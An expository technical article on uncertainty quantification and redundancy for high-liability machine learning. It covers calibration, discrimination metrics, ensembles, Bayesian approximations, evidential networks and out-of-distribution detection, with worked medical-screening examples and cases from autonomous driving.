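# Uncertainty Quantification and Redundancy in High-Liability Machine Learning

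## What makes a prediction high-liability, and two ways to guard against its errors

Uncertainty quantification and redundancy are two safeguards for machine-learning systems whose mistakes can injure people. A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such programs look for tumours on scans, screen people with diabetes for eye disease and steer cars, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely the system's output is to be wrong for each input. Redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that one can fail without the whole system failing.

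### Harm, and someone who must answer for it

In machine learning, a "prediction" is any best guess a model makes about the present or the future. "This scan shows a bleed" is a prediction. A prediction is high-liability when an error can cause serious harm and someone is legally responsible for that harm.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk, but the risk can be very low. At the 2022 fatality rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

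It is less settled who is legally responsible for the harm. If AI software that checks brain CT scans for bleeding misses a bleed, and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may suffer irreversible brain damage and sue. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, wants responsibility to fall on the software's makers and vendors, and possibly on health systems that require its use. The software can also increase the doctor's legal risk when it is right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials in which jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had seen none, and less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they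 had data on the AI's error rate.

Driving software makes predictions of the same kind many times a second about what the objects ahead are and where they will move. Here the maker may be the one sued. Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's 2023 death in Arizona, in a crash that involved its Full Self-Driving software (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*).

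### What a classifier gets wrong

Many of these systems are or contain classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". The classifier first computes a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the input resembles the examples of disease it learned from. It then flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because more people reach the threshold, both with and without the disease. For example, Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that an autonomous system that looks for diabetic damage to the retina had a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a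 specificity of 89% to 94% in two studies.

An invented screening programme with figures of the same order examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, 5 of them in a rare form. The classifier misses 10 of the 100, including 3 of the 5 rare cases, and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people.

| Group | People | Flagged | Not flagged | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
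| Common form of the disease | 95 | 88 | 7 | 92.6% |
| Rare form of the disease | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Healthy | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 | 95% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 | 94.95% |

The classifier finds only two of the five people with the rare form, yet its overall sensitivity is still 90% (90 out of 100) and its specificity is 95%. Sensitivity would have been 93% if it had found all five and 88% if it had found none. A buyer who saw only the overall sensitivity could not tell these situations apart.

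Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 people whom the classifier puts in the right class, is an even poorer guide. A program that declared everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would miss every sick person. Machine-learning researchers nonetheless tend to work with averages like this. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in a webinar that they may be happy with 95% or 97%, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, also reports that Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, thinks safety engineers worry about worst-case accuracy, especially where the risk is high.

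### The data behind the figures

Developers need separate sets of examples for training, calibration and testing. The classifier learns its internal settings from the training data, which are usually inputs that people have labelled with the right answer. Developers use the calibration data to adjust its stated probabilities, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% probability turn out positive. They measure how often it errs on the test data, which are new to the classifier. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the test data. They add that calibration takes comparatively few examples, provided these resemble the cases the system will be used on as closely as possible.

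That requirement is hard to meet. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a system and the cases it handles in use, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. One is that the training data may leave out conditions that occur in practice, such as stop signs in harsh weather. Another is that developers may have used simulated examples because real ones were too rare or dangerous to collect, and the simulation may differ from the real world.

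The remaining cause is how these systems learn. Training usually minimises the average error, and a model can often lower that average by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones. The average stays low as long as the rare cases stay rare. But patients differ between hospitals, and the committee says the problem is frequent when an imaging system trained at a university hospital is moved to one that serves, for example, military veterans or a rural population.

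The screening classifier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a specialist clinic adopts it, and half the clinic's patients with the disease have the rare form. If the unchanged software still finds 40% of the rare cases and 92.6% of the common ones, it will find about 66 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 90.

### Two safeguards

An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies an output and indicates how far to trust it. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart disease data set, fitted a simple statistical model to each, and compared the models' risk estimates for two patients. The average estimates were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A doctor could reasonably want more tests before acting on the less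 stable estimate.

Once a system has such a number, it can respond to doubt by abstaining (giving no answer), deferring (passing the case to a human or another system), or gathering more information. The National Academies advise that if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may be enough to identify it.

All this works only if the uncertainty estimate is high when a prediction is likely to be wrong, and sometimes it is not. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2023) uses the term "unsafe prediction failure" for a wrong output with no sign of low confidence, or with misleadingly high confidence. Suppose the three missed rare cases in the screening example all scored close to zero, because the rare form looks much like healthy tissue and the training data contained almost none of it. An uncertainty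 estimate derived from those scores would place the three patients' results among the safest of the day.

Redundancy can still catch errors that the classifier does not flag as uncertain. A radiologist who reads every scan, or a blood test for every participant, does not depend on the classifier's uncertainty estimates. This is the main difference between the safeguards, since those estimates pick out only the cases that are doubtful by the system's own measure. Redundancy also takes more work. Deferral might send a few hundred people for a second look, whereas a full second reading covers all 10,000.

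Both safeguards work only if they lead to action, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. A test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its failure to classify her for several seconds was a reason to slow down. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking to lessen a collision, and relied on the human operator as the only backup. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone until about one second before impact.

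A system's check on itself can also fail. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so fails to warn the driver in time. The inquiry covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The regulator had reached no finding when it asked Tesla for more data in July 2026 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

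### Early calls for uncertainty estimates in medicine

Redundancy is a long-established tool of safety engineering. Uncertainty quantification was also routine in some fields before medical AI researchers took much notice of it. *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov, 2019) was an early appeal for its use in medicine, written by people who knew it from nuclear weapons work. The paper called for a "principled and formal" discipline like the one in nuclear stockpile stewardship, where supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests and somebody has to establish how far the simulations can be trusted.

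In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Edmon Begoli said medical AI was "very far behind" in this respect and that the hardest obstacle was the lack of theory. Nuclear physicists can use equations to calculate how a system should behave before anyone observes it. A neural network learns its decisions from data, and no comparable theory specifies what those decisions should be. The comparison with nuclear stewardship therefore gives hospitals a goal more than a method they could copy.

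Two years later, Kompa and colleagues argued that medical models should be able to answer "I don't know". They pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not abstain, and that their developers had not reported calibration. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, found that medical AI systems still fail to quantify or communicate uncertainty in a way that fits clinical reasoning.

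### The safety argument

Safety engineers usually present their reasons for trusting a system as a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. For a system that uses both safeguards, the argument needs five premises:

1. The uncertainty score ranks errors above correct answers. Suppose the screening programme can re-examine the 500 people with the most uncertain results. A score unrelated to the errors would place only about 25 of the 505 errors among them and, on average, half a patient out of the ten whom the classifier missed.
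2. The stated confidence holds for the patient at hand and not only on average. Of the 9,415 people whom the classifier does not flag, 99.9% are healthy, so "99.9% certain" would be a true statement about the group. Three of the five people with the rare form would receive the same assurance. Kompa and colleagues liken the gap to that between the average survival rate for a cancer and a forecast for one particular patient.
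3. Whoever receives the deferred cases handles them better than the system would have. A tired or distracted human may not.
4. Redundant components seldom fail together. If two classifiers each miss 10 of the 100 patients, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same patient about once in every 100. If they learned from the same data they may miss the same ten, which is an example of common-cause failure, the failure of several components for one shared reason.
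5. The evidence covers the people on whom the system is used. Distribution shift is the usual reason why it does not.

The conclusion is that the safeguards reduce the risk to those people to a tolerable level. Each premise is a matter of degree, and how well it must hold depends on how much risk is tolerable. Some premises are also more necessary than others. A system with useless uncertainty scores might still be safe if a good second component checked every case, and a system with no second component might be safe if it deferred nearly all the cases it would get wrong to someone competent. Premise 5 has no such substitute, because the evidence for the other four comes from tests on particular people, and if the patients in the clinic are different, nobody yet knows whether those four premises hold for the patients.

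## What an uncertainty score claims

A model's probabilities can match observed frequencies without separating sick patients from healthy ones, and even probabilities that separate them may not indicate which outputs are wrong. The safety argument depends on distinguishing these properties because premise 1 requires higher uncertainty for errors than for correct answers, while premise 2 requires a stated probability to hold for the individual patient.

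### Three properties, one small table

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If Y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for anyone else, a calibrated model satisfies, for every probability p that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

Discrimination is the ability to tell positive from negative cases. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random sick person gets a higher probability than a random healthy one. Ties count half:

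AUROC = P(p_sick > p_healthy) + ½ P(p_sick = p_healthy)

Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The same formula measures how well a model ranks its own errors, once wrong and correct outputs replace sick and healthy people. With u as the estimated chance that an output is wrong,

error-ranking AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_correct) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_correct)

A hypothetical model illustrates all three. It gives each of 100 patients a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and flags everyone at 50% or above.

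| Stated probability | Patients | With the disease | Observed frequency | Gap | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 15 points | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points | 10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the share of patients in each row: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Real scores take many values, so evaluators first sort them into bins and compare each bin's average probability with its observed frequency.

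Pairing each of the 50 sick people with each of the 50 healthy people gives 2,500 pairs for measuring discrimination. The sick person has the higher probability in 1,500 pairs and ties in 700, so the AUROC is 1,850 / 2,500 = 0.74, counting each tie as half. For error ranking, pairing the 30 wrong outputs with the 70 correct ones gives 2,100 pairs. The wrong output is more uncertain in 600 and ties in 1,300, so the AUROC is 1,250 / 2,100, or about 0.60. The model's uncertainty therefore ranks wrong outputs above correct ones only a little better than chance, even though its probabilities separate sick from healthy people tolerably well.

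The Brier score is the average of (p − Y)², so lower is better. A sick patient given a 10% probability of being sick adds 0.81 to the sum, and a healthy patient given the same probability adds 0.01. The average over all 100 patients is 0.218. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, so it is useful as an overall measure but poor for identifying which of the two raised it.

### Recalibrating with a temperature

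The model in the table is overconfident because its probabilities are too close to 0 and 100%. Guo and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and reported that calibration can get worse even as the classification error rate falls. Their remedy is temperature scaling, a single adjustment made after training.

A neural network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before that step. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, a T near zero pushes all the probability onto one class, and a very large T spreads it evenly. With two classes the effect is easy to work out by hand, since the odds are raised to the power 1/T:

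p_new / (1 − p_new) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

With T = 2, a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1), 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. These match the observed frequencies exactly, so ECE drops from 0.12 to zero and the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.200. Both AUROCs stay the same because the ranking of patients doesn't change. The remaining Brier score of 0.200 comes from patients with the same predicted probability having different outcomes, and only better discrimination would reduce it.

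Developers usually choose the T that makes the outcomes in held-out data most probable, though *MOMO* (2021), a program that sorts scans from outside hospitals into an archive, chose the T with the lowest ECE. Either way, the same T applies to every patient, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another. A T that works well at one hospital may also work poorly at the next. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift.

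### Perfect calibration that finds nobody

A model that gives everyone in the screening example a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 10,000 people have the disease. It is also useless, because every comparison between two people is a tie.

For contrast, suppose the screening classifier from the previous section reports only two probabilities, each equal to the observed frequency of sickness in its group. It flags 585 people, of whom 90 are sick, and gives each a probability of 15.4%. It gives the other 9,415 people, of whom 10 are sick, a probability of 0.1%.

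| Model | ECE | AUROC | Error-ranking AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| Screening classifier | 0 | 0.925 | 0.985 | 0.0086 |

ECE cannot distinguish the two models, and the Brier score barely does. The Brier score is tiny for both because the disease is rare, so it means little unless compared with the score from always predicting the disease's overall frequency.

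The error-ranking AUROC of 0.985 is more misleading. It looks like strong support for premise 1, but it mostly reflects false alarms, which make up 495 of the classifier's 505 errors. Each flag has an 84.6% chance of being wrong, so the false alarms rank as highly uncertain. The ten missed patients all have an uncertainty score of 0.1%, the same as 9,405 healthy people. For those ten errors alone, the AUROC is 0.495. A doctor who re-examined the 500 most uncertain people would see none of the ten, because the classifier had already flagged all 500. Premise 1 therefore has to hold separately for misses.

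Improving the ranking is hard even on ordinary images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most had an error-ranking AUROC within 0.014 of a plain network's. Two did considerably better, but lost that advantage when the test was to withhold the most uncertain answers, because they classified images less accurately to begin with.

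### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall and badly wrong about a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people screened have a parent with the disease, and 55 of the 100 cases occur among them. Their risk is 5.5%, while everyone else's is 0.5%. The model that gives everyone 1% understates the first group's risk more than fivefold and overstates the second group's twofold, but the errors cancel, so its predicted total still matches the actual 100 cases.

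*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. For a set of X-rays, a model predicts a 50% chance that each patient will need a cast. If half of those patients need one, the model is calibrated. Yet the set may be an even mix of patients who certainly need a cast and patients who certainly don't, whom the model cannot tell apart.

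Calibration within groups would require that, for every group g and every stated probability p,

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p, group = g) = p

Computer scientists call a score multicalibrated when it is calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. This is much harder to check than ordinary calibration, because each further division by age, sex or hospital leaves fewer people to count. In a group of 100 people with a stated risk of 1%, an evaluator would find no cases 37% of the time if that figure were right and 61% of the time if the true risk were half as large, so finding none would hardly help the evaluator tell which was correct.

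There is also a limit that more data would not remove. A group is useful only if the doctor can tell who belongs to it before the diagnosis. Family history qualifies, but "people with the rare form" does not, since anyone known to be in that group is already known to be ill. Calibration within groups can protect these patients only through some visible trait that they share. (Class-conditional coverage, which a later section on conformal prediction takes up, starts from the true disease instead.)

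### Two ensembles with the same average

The model's 50% in the X-ray example could reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data could reduce it. Fan links aleatoric uncertainty to biological variability, such as unpredictable responses to treatment, and epistemic uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. The distinction matters to a hospital because a blurred scan calls for another scan, while a poorly trained model needs better training.

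The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no question,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. An ensemble is several models trained for the same task, and its members may give different probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual decomposition:

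H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, and mutual information represents the epistemic part. Mutual information is how much knowing the correct member would reveal about the answer, and it grows as the members disagree more.

Two ensembles of five members can both average 0.5. In the first, every member gives 0.5. In the second, the members give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.469 bits for 0.9 or 0.1 and 1 bit for 0.5, so the members' average entropy in the second ensemble is (4 × 0.469 + 1) / 5 = 0.575 bits.

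| Members' probabilities | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.575 bits | 0.425 bits |

A doctor who saw only the 50% could not tell the ensembles apart. The unanimous ensemble's 50% is usually taken to mean that the scan is ambiguous, and the divided ensemble's 50% to mean that its members have not learned to classify the scan.

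### Whether the two kinds can be separated

That reading has drawn heavy criticism in recent years. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a model has no information, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The divided ensemble above has a higher epistemic score. The formula reaches its maximum of 1 bit when only two possibilities remain, certainly yes and certainly no, even though that state excludes every probability in between.

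Researchers disagree on what the right answer would be. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that epistemic uncertainty in this two-possibility case is maximal if defined as disagreement, but almost zero if defined by how many models remain plausible. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty, the supposedly irreducible part, can also shrink when more features are measured, as when a clinic adds a blood test to a scan.

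In practice the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the estimates, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Two scores from separate methods correlated at only 0.15, so the high correlations come more from the formula than from the images.

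The most damaging objection for high-liability uses is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), which can be illustrated with two hospitals. At hospital A, where all the training data come from, each patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, independent of the others. At hospital B, either everyone has it or no one does, and nothing at A indicates which. For a patient at B, the mutual information is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. No amount of data from A reduces it, but a single patient from B removes it entirely. Young concludes that "epistemic" covers both a need for more data and a need for different data, and that a single number cannot distinguish them.

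One objection is that most people use "reducible" to mean reducible by some kind of data, not necessarily more of the same kind. Young replies that the literal meaning applies in working systems when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases of the usual kind. Total separation between the hospitals is an extreme case, but the problem fades only gradually as the overlap between them grows. If 5 people in 10,000 have the rare form, a training set of a few hundred people will probably contain none.

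Young also shows that ensembles may fail to register this uncertainty, because training drives every member towards the same hedged answer. In an experiment with eight-member ensembles, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the correct value stayed at 0.368 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Such a model passes every calibration check. The unanimous ensemble in the table could therefore have been given an ambiguous scan, or a scan of a disease that was absent from all five members' training data.

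Some of the replies defend the distinction by measuring it better. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took real inputs from 13 data sets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. The two kinds of true uncertainty were also correlated, at 0.42 on one common definition. On that definition, the estimates from a plain ensemble of neural networks were slightly less correlated than the true values. On a broader definition, which also counts the model's own systematic error, they were more correlated. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The study tested predictions of quantities rather than classes such as diseases, so it answers the ImageNet result only indirectly.

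*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead changes the formula, using a variance-based split computed separately for each class. This avoids the inconsistencies that Wimmer and colleagues identified. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) would drop the two terms altogether. They define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision can achieve given the model's beliefs, where the loss reflects how harmful each mistake would be. This suits screening, where a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, whereas entropy treats a 10% and a 90% chance of cancer as equally uncertain.

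Ahdritz and colleagues show that, with enough independent labels per case, a model's aleatoric estimate can provably match the true value, averaged over all cases with the same prediction. Suppose two doctors independently label each X-ray in the 50% group. They will disagree about half the time if the scans are ambiguous, but always agree if the group is a mixture of clear cases. Health outcomes, such as whether a patient develops a disease, happen only once per patient, so there is no second label to compare.

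Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful where a paper defines them and states what the estimate is for. They add that a system meant to abstain can use several scores without these labels, any one of which can block an answer. Premise 1 does not need the labels either, since it concerns only whether errors, especially misses, rank near the top. The labels matter to anyone choosing between another test for this patient, more training data of the same kind, and data from a different source.

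## How uncertainty is estimated in neural networks and language models

A neural network's class probabilities are the uncertainty score that takes the least computation, but they can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled images from those operations "grasper", its average probability for that label was 79%. The average rose to 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, a procedure absent from its training data.

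Researchers have therefore tried other signals: disagreement among several networks, the effect of random changes to one network, and the distance between a new input and the training data. With a language model, they can also ask the same question many times and compare the answers.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same kind, trained separately on the same data. Each training run starts from different random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and goes through the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and its uncertainty estimate is how much the networks disagree. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so the networks should agree on inputs that resemble those data and may differ elsewhere.

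Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", largely because of benchmark results from 2019 and 2020. An ensemble usually has five networks, and adding more brings little improvement. They also note that the advantage of ensembles narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks properly.

An ensemble does not compare a new input with the training inputs, so when its members give the same answer, as they did in Young's experiment, their disagreement is low even if the input is unlike the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives the same warning about networks used in place of engineering simulations.

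Recent work suggests that such convergence is fairly common. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Independently trained members computed almost the same thing, so they barely disagreed. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew. This is odd because a larger network has more weights to determine from the same data, which should leave more uncertainty. The experiments used simple networks, and the paper leaves the cause open.

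*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers averaging as an explanation for why large networks agree with one another. Suppose individual networks' probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averages of 25 such networks would have a standard deviation of only 4 points (20 divided by the square root of 25), so several ensembles of 25 would agree closely. If a large network works internally like an average of many smaller ones, several large networks will agree for the same reason, whether or not they are right.

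### Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian approximations

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network repeatedly, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), for example, used 20 runs per input.

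The method is popular in medical imaging because it works with any network that already has dropout. But all the altered versions come from one trained network and tend to repeat its mistakes. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses and which is unrelated to the patient. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) adds that dropout tends to mark large regions of an image as slightly uncertain instead of locating the errors.

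Bayesian statistics defines exactly what these methods approximate. Instead of settling on one set of weights w, Bayes' rule gives every possible set a probability in light of the training data D. The prediction for an input x is the average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces p(w | D) with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Training then learns a centre and a width for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

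The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and measures how quickly its fit to the training data worsens as the weights change. Suppose the total loss, the measure of misfit that training minimises, rises by ½h(w − ŵ)² when a weight w moves away from its trained value ŵ. The standard deviation of that weight is then 1/√h, so a steeper rise in the loss means less uncertainty about the weight. For example, the standard deviation is 0.1 when h = 100 and 1 when h = 1.

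This method requires no retraining. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) explains that the difficult step is computing the Hessian, a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 10 million weights would need 100 trillion entries. Developers therefore approximate the table or apply the method only to the network's last layer. The last-layer approach ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

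Variational and Laplace methods usually explore the area around one solution, whereas ensemble members start from different points and reach quite different solutions. This is the usual explanation for why ensembles perform better. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that most researchers now consider dropout less well calibrated than Laplace methods, both of which need less compute than ensembles.

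### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single run. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, instead of one probability. The estimated chance of disease is a / (a + b). A larger total, a + b, indicates a firmer estimate, much as a larger number of similar patients would. Outputs of (8, 2) and (800, 200) both give an estimate of 80%, but the second implies far more evidence.

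The approach has become attractive in medicine because it takes little computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers using it to grade prostate cancer and analyse eye images, among other tasks.

The trouble is that the training data contain one diagnosis per patient and never the right value of a + b. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a wide class of these networks would learn under ideal training. For two classes and the most common choice of starting values, the result is

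(a, b) = (1 + νq, 1 + ν(1 − q))

where q is the patient's true chance of disease and ν is a constant that the developer fixes, directly or indirectly, before training. For a patient whose true chance is 80%, ν = 10 gives (9, 3), an estimate of 75% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With ν = 100 the output is (81, 21), an estimate of 79% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The number of patients in the training data appears nowhere in the formula. In experiments, too, the networks' epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

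Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise concluded that the uncertainty values from these methods are relative, not absolute. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), an influential early paper supporting the approach, acknowledged that nothing guarantees high uncertainty far from the training data, but reported experiments in which it rose there. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical objection and uses the method as a heuristic.

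That defence has some force here, because premise 1 requires only a good ranking of errors, and a heuristic could supply one. But no theory guarantees the ranking, so a developer would have to test it on every new task. Shen and colleagues think that evidential networks have done well in practice because a + b works as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. They got better results by training an evidential network to imitate several networks, each fitted to a different random subset of the data. Predictions still take little compute, but training takes more because the several networks must be trained first.

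### Distance from the training data

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a field of its own, called out-of-distribution detection. Many of its methods use the features that a network computes just before its final answer. The developer stores the average μ of the training features and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features z, the Mahalanobis distance d is

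d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This distance in effect counts standard deviations from the training average. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 among the training scans. A scan 5 units from the average on the first feature is very unusual (d = 5), while a scan 5 units from the average on the second is ordinary (d = 0.5). Other methods measure the distance to the most similar training cases, or estimate how dense the training data are around the new scan.

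Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical data sets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Using networks already trained on a medical task, they tested whether each detector gave higher scores to foreign images than to familiar ones. The results below are averages for the hardest realistic case, in which the foreign images are medically related to the familiar ones.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
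|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance at several layers | Features | 0.96 |
| ViM | Features and class scores | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance at one layer | Features | 0.79 |
| Nearest training cases | Features | 0.72 |
| Highest class probability | Class probabilities | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Class probabilities | 0.53 |

Dropout was hardly better than guessing. The results were different on ordinary photographs, where methods that use class probabilities did better. A hospital therefore cannot choose a detector based on the standard photograph benchmarks.

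The winner's score of 0.96 is less reassuring than it looks because the method reacted mainly to changes in the image's appearance, such as those caused by a different scanner. It separated foreign cells from familiar ones almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse on a different type of cell from the same scanner and institution. The second test resembles the case where a disease new to the software appears in the same hospital, on the same scanner.

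Feature distances do not always outperform uncertainty-based methods either. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) tested whether detectors would flag images containing vascular stents, which were absent from the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.43 to 0.44, worse than chance and well below every uncertainty-based method. One of those methods improved from 0.48 to 0.82 when the researchers scored each image by its highest uncertainty instead of its average, presumably because a stent covers only a small part of the image.

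Distance measures how unusual an input is, not how likely the model is to misclassify it. An unusual scan can be easy to classify, and a typical one can be misclassified because it lies close to the boundary between healthy and sick. Distance-based methods are therefore more useful alongside an ensemble than in place of one.

### How the methods compare

These methods differ most clearly in how much computation they need. The table gives typical figures, mostly from Gillis and Trappenberg. A "run" is one pass of an input through a network.

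| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 networks | 5 runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network | 10 to 20 runs |
| Variational inference | 1 network with twice the parameters | Several runs |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1 network, plus a calculation afterwards | About 1 run |
| Evidential network | 1 network | 1 run |
| Distance or density | 1 network, plus stored statistics | About 1 run |

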